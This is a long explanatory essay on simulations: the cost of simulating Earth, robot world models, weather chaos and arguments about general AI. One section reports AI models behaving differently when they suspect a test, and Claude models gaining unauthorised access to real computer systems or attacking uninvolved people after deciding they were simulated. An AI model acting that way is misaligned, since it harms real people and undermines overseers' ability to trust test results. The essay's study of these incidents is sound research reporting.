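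Vazza's running times also depend on the neutrino. Lloyd estimates that the electromagnetic interactions in ordinary matter could carry out about $10^{15}$ operations per bit per second. A quantum computer that simulated the Earth's $10^{51}$ bits at this rate would need about $10^{66}$ operations per second. Vazza's black hole could perform $10^{67}$ even at its lower speed, so it might simulate the planet's chemistry faster than real time. Vazza tries steps of $10^{-20}$ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, and a simulated second then takes between 40 seconds and about three hours.

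A simulation also doesn't have to run in real time. Its inhabitants couldn't tell it was slow, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down with everything else. Vazza calculates that the black hole would last at least $10^{35}$ seconds before evaporating. Even at 100 million years per simulated second, it would have time to simulate about a trillion years of the Earth's history if the heat from errors didn't stop it. Vazza calls such a slow simulation implausible for any purpose, but that is a judgement about what the simulators would want.

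### Simulating only what people notice

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) began the modern debate about whether we live in a simulation. It argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument requires that an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to run huge numbers of these simulations.

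Bostrom agreed from the start that simulating the whole universe at the quantum level is infeasible without new physics. His simulation needs only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. It could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. When someone looked through an electron microscope, the simulator could fill in what they saw.

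On this view, most of the computation goes into simulating people's brains. One estimate, scaled up from the processing in the retina, is about $10^{14}$ operations per second for each brain. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$. The senses add little, since they deliver only about $10^8$ bits per second. Bostrom multiplied these rates by 100 billion people living 50 years each, at 30 million seconds per year, to get $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations for all of human history.

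The factors actually multiply to about $10^{34}$ to $10^{37}$ operations, but the difference hardly matters, because Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. It could finish in well under a thousandth of a second. By contrast, Vazza's neutrino-resolution Earth requires $4 \times 10^{82}$ operations for a single second.

Bostrom's figure assumes that simulating a brain down to its synapses would be enough to give it experiences, and it covers only the brains. He adds that the simulator would also have to track our computers down to their logic elements, because people use them to get results they can check. In 2003 he considered the extra computation negligible, but he noted that our machines might eventually take more computation to simulate than our brains. Lloyd's high estimate for the world's computers was $10^{31}$ operations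 in two years, a hundredth of Bostrom's lower figure for all of human history, and computing has grown enormously since 2001.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that Vazza missed the point by assuming that a simulation has to be complete. He adds that even if complete simulations were possible, a simulator with a given budget could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones, so we would be much more likely to live in a simplified one.

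Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown make the same objection in *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2026), published in the same journal as Vazza's paper. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post about their commentary, they accept that Vazza's three conclusions are probably correct but say he refuted a claim Bostrom never made. They compare Bostrom's simulation to a video game, which can show a car hitting a wall without simulating the molecules in either.

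Edge and Brown also cite research by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimated that people process only about 10 bits of information per second when they read, play games or memorise numbers. That figure measures how quickly people turn information into decisions. The brain may still need $10^{14}$ or more operations per second to do it, so the low rate doesn't show that experience takes little computation to simulate. Edge and Brown acknowledge that producing those few bits could take a lot of computation, but they expect it to take far less than simulating physics at the Planck scale, and Bostrom's estimates support this.

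Another reply to Vazza, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, proposes a simulation that computes events as observers need them, modelled on how living things process information.

### The cost of shared experiments

Vazza had considered a simulation of experience in his original paper. He accepted that physics places no obvious limit on simulating a single mind and feeding it a detailed hallucination. But he argued that simulating many people requires a consistent model of the world they share, and that once they start doing physical experiments, the model would soon have to cover the Earth down to very small scales. In a footnote, he allowed that this would not be necessary if all the scientists were unconscious characters who report fake measurements.

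Edge and Brown reply that Vazza asserts this escalation without showing that it happens. They say a simulation has to be consistent only where someone is checking it, so it doesn't have to compute the Earth's interior when nobody is probing it. In a post on Mastodon in April 2026, Vazza stood by his result. A follow-up comment, evidently also his, says he tested only the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

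Neither side has calculated the computing resources needed to keep shared experiments consistent, but they probably depend on the experiment. If two laboratories sequence DNA from the same sample ten years apart, the simulator can invent a sequence the first time and look it up the second. Storing the sequence takes little memory by these standards. Lloyd's high estimate for everything stored on the world's computers in 2001 was $10^{21}$ bits, which is $10^{30}$ times less than Vazza's neutrino-resolution Earth would need.

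The neutrino itself may also take little computation to simulate. Physicists record a pattern of light in a detector and use it to work out the particle's energy and direction. A simulator could choose both at random, with the right probabilities, and produce the matching pattern of light. It wouldn't have to move a neutrino through the planet in steps of $10^{-32}$ seconds, or simulate rock that the neutrino passed through without effect. Vazza's minimum resolution follows only if the simulator calculates the whole journey to produce the signal.

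Experiments are harder to fake when people can check the answer but the simulator has no shortcut to it. Suppose someone picks a thousand-digit number at random and a quantum computer reports its factors. Anyone can multiply the factors to check them, so the simulator has to find the real ones. It could do so with its own quantum computer, and the computing resources it needed would depend on the calculation, not on the size of the Earth. Vazza's escalation would be real if many natural processes also had microscopic details that affected later observations in ways only a full calculation could reproduce. Nobody has shown how common such processes are.

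Bostrom's simulators could also deal with mistakes by editing the memories of anyone who noticed an inconsistency, or by going back a few seconds and rerunning the simulation. If they could do this reliably, a very crude simulation could be enough, and no measurement made inside it could show how much computing it needed.

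## How close do today's simulated environments come to the real world?

Engineers already train and test robots, self-driving cars and software agents in simulated environments. These only have to be accurate enough that an agent that does well in them also does well in the real world, whereas Bostrom's simulation has to seem real to the people living in it. Engineers call any drop in performance between simulation and the real world the sim-to-real gap.

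There are two main ways to build a simulated environment. One is to write a physics engine, a program that uses rules and measurements supplied by people to calculate how objects move. The other is to train a world model, a neural network that uses patterns in recordings to generate what an agent would see next.

### Physics engines

A physics engine for a simulated warehouse stores the state as a list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of every robot and box. At each short time step $\Delta t$, the engine adds up the forces $F$ on an object of mass $m$, then updates the object's velocity $v$ and position $x$:

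$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}\,\Delta t.$$

A second program, called a renderer, draws what the robot's camera would see.

A physics engine's time steps cause errors even if the forces are exactly right. Suppose a ball falls one metre in steps of a hundredth of a second. After 45 steps the engine puts it 1.5 centimetres below the floor, while a real ball in a vacuum would still be about 7 millimetres above it. Steps a tenth as long would cut the error to about a tenth but take ten times as much computation. The engine also needs a rule for getting the ball back out of the floor, and different engines use different rules.

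Contact between objects is probably the largest source of error in simulations of robots that handle things. Many physics engines treat objects as perfectly rigid and describe the friction between two surfaces with a single number, whereas real friction varies with dust, moisture and wear. These simplifications matter little for a robot that drives across a floor, but a robot hand does nearly all its work by touching things. Cloth, cables and liquids are even harder to simulate because they change shape.

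When engineers don't know a physical quantity exactly, they can vary it in simulation, a method called domain randomisation. If the friction of a plastic cube lies somewhere between two values, they train the robot on thousands of simulated cubes across that range, so that the real cube is one more variation. OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to handle a Rubik's Cube. It reported in 2019 that the real hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time and easier ones 60% of the time. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the neural network controlling the hand had to learn only how to turn them.

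Someone still has to write the simulation engine and decide which parts of the environment vary. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that perfect simulators are too expensive to build for most problems, and that agents for those problems will need training data from learned simulators instead.

### Learned world models

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes how a learned world model replaces the real environment in tests of a robot's policy. The policy receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the box", and produces an action. In a real test, the robot then moves and the camera takes the next image, whereas in a simulated test the world model generates the next image from the action and the previous images. The policy responds with another action, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether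 the banana is in the box.

The network can learn from recordings how bananas slide and roll, so nobody has to write down a law of friction. But each generated picture becomes part of the input for the next, so mistakes accumulate. If every picture had a 1% chance of introducing a serious mistake, only 37% of hundred-picture videos would be free of one. A video model also usually has only pictures to show where the banana is, while a physics engine stores its exact position.

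Some designs combine the two methods. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, a driving system that generates the car's camera images as the car drives. It runs inside a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, which handles the traffic and the physics, including collisions. The network supplies the realistic images, which are hard to program.

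### How well simulated scores match real ones

The most detailed comparisons test a learned world model against a physics engine, because researchers can run hundreds of trials in both from identical starting positions. *PrimeSim* (2026) did this with eight policies for a robot arm, each starting from the same 300 positions. In LIBERO, a conventional simulator, the policies' success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The PrimeSim world model ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO. Its estimated success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and by no more than 7.0 for any policy.

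A second world model in the same test, made by training a public video generator on LIBERO recordings, was off by 8.3 points on average. It underestimated the three best policies most. Their success rates in LIBERO were 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0%, but the errors that *PrimeSim* reports imply world-model scores of 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which put the best policy last of the three.

World models can also show successes that didn't happen. *DreamTrue* (2026) gave several of them recorded actions from two-armed robots in another conventional simulator, and people judged the resulting videos. The existing models often showed a robot completing its task after a grasp that had failed. The straight line that best fits the existing models' scores implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time. The DreamTrue model, which was trained further to follow the robot's actions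 more faithfully, reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 points. There were ten recordings for each of the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, so an error of 7 points is less than one attempt in ten.

Even a world model that perfectly matched the conventional simulator in these two tests would reproduce the simulator's errors. Other researchers have compared learned world models with real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreated the trials behind RoboArena, a public ranking of policies tested on real robots, and needed only 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor to test eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used six policies from the same ranking and a world model designed to predict failures as well as successes. Both papers used a general-purpose AI model to judge the videos. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*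 (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made smaller comparisons.

| World model | Policies | Real trials | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Public ranking | Correlation of 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 per policy | Correlation of 0.983 |
| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | Several, on 4 tasks | 20 per policy and task | Strong correlation, scores slightly too high |
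| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3, on 3 tasks | 5 per policy and task | Better correlation than an earlier model, scores too high |

A correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, not that they are equal. If three policies really succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time and a simulator gives them 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is perfect but every score is 20 points too high. Such a simulator can help choose the best policy, but it is a poor guide to whether that policy is safe to use. The last two world models in the table seem to have a milder form of this fault.

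The number of trials is also small. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 real attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%, so a simulated score of 60% could be almost exactly right or badly wrong. A high correlation is easier to get when the policies differ a lot in skill, as the eight in *PrimeSim* did by design.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the first picture and the policy's whole sequence of actions. This tests whether the model can predict the results of given actions, but not whether the policy would choose the same actions if it were given generated pictures. *RoboWorld* had the policy choose its actions from the generated pictures, which is a harder test because a flaw in one picture can lead the policy to do something it would never do in reality.

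These results may not hold for new policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Training a policy in a world model makes such flaws more likely to matter, because the policy is rewarded for whatever works there, including grasps that would fail in reality but that the model tends to show as successes.

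### Does simulation have a ceiling?

In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published on Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that practice in simulation could take AI far beyond human ability at most real-world tasks. Programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against themselves. One of Lee's readers, Isaac King, suggested that the same method could work much more widely, since the real world also follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. Lee agrees that this can work for simple mechanical tasks, such as handling a Rubik's Cube, but thinks it gets much harder as tasks become more complex.

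Lee's main example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they still had trouble with unusual traffic patterns and with directions from police officers. He argues that these situations are hard to simulate because an accurate simulation of a police officer would have to include the officer's brain.

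Lee also mentioned that Waymo's driverless service didn't yet use freeways. In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in parts of its mapped service areas. This doesn't settle the argument, because Waymo had also collected far more real driving data by then.

The police officer is a weaker example than it looks. A car only has to interpret a raised palm and predict what the officer is likely to do next, and a simulator can learn both from recordings without modeling the officer's neurons. But recordings of unusual situations are rare, so a simulator will probably get those situations wrong, mostly for lack of data rather than computing power.

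Missing information is a harder problem. Lee imagines that China's leader wants an AI system to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. A simulated war would need to start from the right facts, such as where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons its allies have, how good morale is and whether the American public would support intervention. No amount of computing can deduce these from the laws of physics. Waymo can correct its simulator using tens of millions of miles of real driving, but nobody can carry out practice invasions to correct a simulated one.

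Planners could treat these unknowns the way robot engineers treat friction. They could test each strategy against thousands of combinations of troop numbers and morale to find which ones work in most cases. This might show that some of the unknowns hardly affect the choice of strategy, though it wouldn't reveal their true values. The method fails for anything the planners haven't thought of, such as a kind of weapon they don't know exists.

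Lee makes a similar point about rockets. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to choose which details to leave out, and to choose well they need to know how rockets fail. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who know this can include sloshing in the simulator, but they can also design the tank to prevent it. If they don't know, they will probably leave it out, and the simulated launches won't show the problem.

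Learned world models partly address this objection, because a network can learn an effect that nobody has named, but only if the recordings contain it. The robot results therefore support Lee's main claim that people must collect real data before building a realistic simulation. They also show that testing can require few resources once the data exist, as with the 100 hours that *RoboWorld* needed.

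The argument that the real world is too complex to model hardly applies to tasks done on computers. Lee notes that a program that wins at chess has won the real game, even if the board is digital. Similarly, an agent that practises fixing bugs in a copy of a real program is doing nearly the same job it will do later. But the copy may leave out other parts of the job, such as dealing with a customer who asked for the wrong thing.

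### How rich does a training world have to be?

Lee asks whether skills learned in a simulation carry over to a particular real task. Other researchers ask whether a simulated world could be rich enough to produce general intelligence, as evolution did on Earth. If that required simulating the Earth in anything like the detail Vazza considered, nobody could ever do it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that this much detail is unnecessary. He thinks almost all the complexity that mattered in evolution came from other organisms. A simulation of evolution needs many agents anyway, and they provide this complexity for one another without extra computation. Simulating the physics of materials accurately takes a great deal of computation, but Christiano doubts that human intelligence depended on exactly how materials break. A simulator could substitute some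 other complicated rule for breaking, and this would work about as well until the agents began to build technology that relied on real materials, by which time they would already be intelligent.

Rough arithmetic supports him on the amount of computation needed. Suppose that simulating the nervous systems of all the animals on Earth took $10^{25}$ operations per second, and that the designers allowed another $4 \times 10^{24}$ for the surroundings. The Earth's surface is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, so every ten-metre square would get about 800 billion operations per second. A single modern graphics card can do more than that, but it is enough for a fairly detailed video game.

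The arithmetic depends on which animals need detailed surroundings. There may be $10^{21}$ animals alive at once, most of them tiny worms. If each one needed its own detailed surroundings, the same computing budget would allow only 4,000 operations per second per animal. Christiano's argument suggests that the worms could need very little detail, but nobody has run an experiment large enough to test this.

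Other agents may not be enough to produce general intelligence. Programs that learned chess, Go and StarCraft by playing against copies of themselves always had equally good opponents, and each became extremely good at one game. They didn't become generally intelligent, probably because nothing in those games rewards it. A rich physical world may not be enough either. Elephants share much the same physical world as people, and they are long-lived, social animals with large brains and trunks that can handle objects, but they haven't developed language or science like ours.

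Human evolution may have depended on a particular combination of conditions, such as large groups, long childhoods, cooked food and nimble fingers. It is hard to tell how unlikely that combination was, because only a species that had met the conditions could try to estimate it.

Language models are the best evidence that an environment that takes little computation to run can produce broad abilities. They learn mostly by predicting text, and supplying the text takes almost no computation compared with running the model. This supports Christiano's view that materials and weather don't have to be simulated in detail. But people wrote much of the text using what they had learned from living in the real world, including how materials break. Language models therefore learn about much of the world's complexity from people's descriptions, which a simulation of evolution from scratch couldn't provide.

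### What a "big world" test would need

A training world can also be too small in the sense of the big world hypothesis. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual tests of continual learning are too easy to outgrow. In one of these, Permuted MNIST, a program must recognise handwritten digits whose pixels have been scrambled, and the scrambling changes abruptly from time to time. Real environments usually change more gradually. A large enough network also soon stops benefiting from extra size on this test.

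They propose two criteria. The first is that extra capacity should always help substantially. They define an agent's capacity $c$ as the most information its memory can hold about everything it has observed. Its error is the average difference between its predictions and the best predictions that anyone could make from the full history. If $L(c)$ is the lowest error possible with capacity $c$, the environment is $k$-complex when

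$$L(c) \propto \frac{1}{c^k},$$

at least roughly. If $k$ is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, however large the agent already is.

This definition handles randomness well. An endless series of fair coin tosses contains unlimited information, but an agent with no memory can make the best possible prediction, a 50% chance of heads. The agent's error is zero, so the coin tosses don't count as a big world.

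The second criterion is that the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. Kumar and colleagues want the agent to keep learning because its memory is limited, not because the rules suddenly change. In Permuted MNIST, even an agent that remembered everything would have to learn each new scrambling. In a big world, an agent with unlimited memory could eventually know all it needed, while a smaller one would have to keep discarding knowledge to make room for more. In their view, forgetting does harm only if the lost information would have helped to predict the future.

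One example is Rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. A cell is on at the next step unless all three are on now, or it and its right-hand neighbour are both off. Like the Game of Life, Rule 110 can run any program. The agent sees only some of the cells and has to predict what they will do next, although the hidden cells keep affecting them.

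In a small experiment, deeper neural networks made smaller errors, roughly as the formula describes. The evidence is only suggestive, because a network's depth isn't the same as the amount of information it can store. The simulated row also had its ends joined, so it had finitely many states and would eventually repeat, though a long row could take an enormous amount of time to do so.

A simulated environment can be as inexhaustible as the real world without resembling it. Rule 110, for example, contains no people, friction or gravity, and practising on it wouldn't help a robot pick up a cup. A simulation can also be very accurate but quickly exhausted. A large network might learn everything it could from a very accurate simulation of one kitchen within a week. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* adds that when an environment is too large for people to simulate in full, designers will have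 to choose which states to simulate first.

### Can agents tell the difference?

An agent that can recognise a simulation may behave differently there, which would make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Companies that test language models now face this problem in practice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

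A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity during the company's own tests. In 43% of transcripts, a judging model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

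OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave best when they suspect that someone is watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Similarly, the robot simulators' rankings were more reliable than their scores.

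OpenAI also reports that better models are better at noticing artificial details, such as made-up data or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular mistake, so a test that looks realistic to current models may look fake to later ones. Building tests from real conversations helps, but a second model often has to make up the output of the software that the tested model uses, and inconsistencies in that output can reveal the simulation.

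Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Real and simulated computers respond to the same commands, so the models' methods worked just as well on the real ones.

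The models had some evidence that the systems were real, but often explained it away. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI*, one model took the correct calendar date as a sign that it was in a simulation, while another eventually stopped on its own. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that a third model rarely considered that its target might be unrelated to the exercise.

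Misleading instructions explain part of this, and the model's experience in training may also contribute. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 situations a model met in training were artificial, and that it then notices a clue that is 20 times as likely in reality as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the situation is real are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%, so a model could reason correctly and still conclude that it was probably in a simulation. But even a 2% chance of harming real people is a good reason not to attack, and Anthropic advises Claude in its published principles to act as if the consequences may be real.

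Some of the failures weren't honest mistakes about probability. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident from the British institute's own tests in which a model had tried to attack people who had no part in the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results.

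A more capable AI might easily tell a simulation from the real world. One proposal is to train an AI in a series of nested simulations, so that it could never be sure it had reached the real world and would behave cautiously there. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that reality has features no such simulation would share, including far more computing power than the AI needs and a believable history of how people came to build the AI. If a superintelligent AI made a clever trade on the stock market, for example, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day, and its operators couldn't plausibly fake them all.

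These clues distinguish the whole world from a small simulation, but an agent in the middle of a task sees only a small part of either, and a few web pages and a login screen can look the same in both. An agent could investigate further before acting, but the models in the incidents mostly carried on with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation is simulated.

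## How much of the world must an agent predict to act well?

Even an excellent simulation can soon stop matching the system it represents. Meteorologists can simulate tomorrow's weather well, but the same simulation run for two months will almost certainly put the storms in the wrong places. Whether this matters to an agent depends on how far ahead and in how much detail it must predict to do its task.

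### Chaos and the two-week limit

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error is $e_0$ at the start and doubles every $d$ days. After $t$ days it has grown to

$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

If errors double every two days, a temperature error of 0.1 degrees grows to 6.4 degrees after six doublings, or 12 days. By then the forecast is probably no better than the average for the season. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, so the forecast would last about 20 days longer. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. These gains are small for the improvements they require, but the formula doesn't rule out a forecast for next year.

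In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A gust that nobody measured can alter a cloud, the cloud can alter a storm, and the storm can alter the weather of a continent. Suppose the last stage, in which errors spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size, takes five days. Suppose also that each earlier stage takes only 63% as long as the one after it, a ratio that follows from a standard theory of turbulence. An error that starts in vanishingly small eddies then reaches the largest systems in

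$$5 \times (1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}.$$

Instruments that detect features half as large add one more term to this sum. The eleventh term adds only about 70 minutes, and the total never exceeds 13.5 days, however many terms follow. If Lorenz was right, better measurements can't extend forecasts indefinitely, though they could in the simpler example.

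The usual estimate is that weather can be predicted at most two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his own 1969 model left out processes that affect the limit. More complete models have since given limits of about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

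### Forecasting in 2026

For decades the best weather forecasts came from physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now beat the best of these models on many measures, with far less computation, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary comparison covering 13 storms from the 2025 Atlantic season. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's model misplaced the storms by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. The comparison left out the European model that forecasters have long treated as the benchmark.

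Forecasts have kept improving since then. RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) describes a model that gives hourly forecasts at a resolution of up to five kilometres and predicts rainfall 60% better than its predecessor. Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* reports that WindBorne Systems forecasts five days ahead as accurately as leading physics-based models forecast one day ahead.

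These gains are mostly within the two-week limit. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announces experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But forecasts at that range generally give the chance that a week will be warmer or wetter than usual, which is much easier to predict than whether it will rain on a particular day.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the neural networks are accurate because their training data leave out small and fast-changing features. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step correctly reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors. But they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step.

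The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, a set of four networks that move forward in steps of different lengths. The network with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may occur simply because the one-hour network has to feed its output back into itself 24 times for each day it forecasts, which gives its errors more chances to accumulate.

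Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small features on large ones without tracking the small ones. Lorenz's limit still applies, because gusts and clouds affect real storms whether or not a model represents them. AI models also have trouble with extreme weather unlike anything in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing small-scale detail is part of the reason.

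Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit more directly. They took GraphCast, another neural network, and adjusted its starting conditions for 732 forecasts from 2020 until each forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. They adjusted a smaller set of forecasts using 32 days of later weather, and those forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

No forecaster could do this in real time, because the method requires data on the future weather. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's faults. Their result shows that some starting conditions lead to good forecasts a month ahead. Lorenz's argument was about whether anyone could find such conditions by measuring the atmosphere, and that remains doubtful.

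### When there is no shortcut

Perfect measurements would remove the problem of chaos, but they wouldn't always make prediction quick. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with much less computation than running it step by step. The orbit of a planet around a single star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position in a million years about as easily as its position tomorrow. No such formula works for every starting pattern in the Game of Life. A computer may have to run all of the first million steps to find out what a complicated pattern will look like at the end of them.

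An agent can still predict an irreducible process in advance if its computer runs faster than the process does. Wolpert's theorems show why it can't do this for a world that includes its own computer. Wolfram also argues that irreducibility is common in nature, and that most processes that aren't obviously simple have it. This is a conjecture based on many computer experiments.

A process can be irreducible in detail and still have features that are easy to predict. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in 2004 for Rule 110 and several of its relatives. In Rule 146, a simpler relative, a cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on now, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. From a random start, the row soon looks like noise.

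We can now divide the row into blocks of three cells and record only whether each block is completely on. Three cells in a row can all be on only if the five cells centered on the same spot were all on one step earlier, the seven cells two steps earlier, and the nine cells three steps earlier. A block is therefore completely on after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side are completely on now. We can apply this coarse rule by hand, and it gives the answer for any later time directly. After 3,000 steps, a block is completely on only if it and the nearest thousand blocks on each side were completely on at the start.

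In a row that starts from coin tosses, the answer soon becomes "no" for every block, so this description is predictable but rather dull. Other coarse descriptions are very useful. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek about a hot-air balloon, which holds more than $10^{28}$ molecules. The pilot can't predict where any of them will go, and those details would only be a distraction. A few numbers, such as the balloon's volume and the temperatures inside and outside, are enough to calculate how much it can lift.

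### Does general intelligence need exact models?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that the unpredictability of complex systems rules out artificial general intelligence, which they define as a machine that equals people or copes with the world about as well as people do. They say the only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. But the brain is a complex system, meaning roughly that its behaviour depends on a long history and that averages lose essential information about it. They hold that nobody can build a good enough model of any such system, and conclude that engineers will never build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow.

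Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, in the way that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop. Rapaport replies that they never supply such a proof. He distinguishes two claims that they tend to merge: that mathematicians currently know no way to model complex systems fully, and that no way could exist. Landgrebe and Smith support the first by reviewing existing methods and their failures. For the second, they rely largely on the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and on the lack of any promising proposals today.

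Rapaport's better objection is that intelligence may not need such a model. Human drivers can't predict traffic exactly, and a self-driving car only has to be about as safe as they are. He adds, following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, that every model has to leave things out, because an agent that attended to every detail would be too overwhelmed to act. On this view, agents need partial models to think at all, and would still need them even if they could build complete ones.

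Recent results in weather forecasting support Rapaport. Landgrebe and Smith describe turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems and say that nobody can model it well enough to calculate its flows. The atmosphere is full of turbulence, yet neural networks forecast the weather well several days ahead, and experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that they do so partly because they ignore the smallest eddies. Landgrebe and Smith are right about the atmosphere if an adequate model has to be exact, but forecasters evidently don't need an exact model, and an intelligent machine may not either.

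Language models are an even bigger problem for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter to why machines will not master human language. Language models now converse fluently and write working programs, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues used one, Claude Fable 5, to edit their paper and write the code for an animation. Its developers trained a network on human writing and other data, without emulating anyone's brain, and the network gained a wide range of abilities. This counts mainly against the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to build a general intelligence. Without that claim, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, even if nobody ever models a brain.

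Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever be as general as a person, or even a crow. They could answer that no current system is as general as a person, but that wouldn't show that none ever will be. Rapaport also underestimated these systems. In 2023 he wrote that language models only appeared to reason and plan, and that they would need help from older, logic-based methods. The Claude models that broke into real companies' computers during security tests carried out multi-step plans in systems they had never seen.

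### Looking again instead of predicting further

Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is the problem of chaos again. It is serious for an agent that predicts once and then acts without further observation, but most agents can observe the world again and update their predictions.

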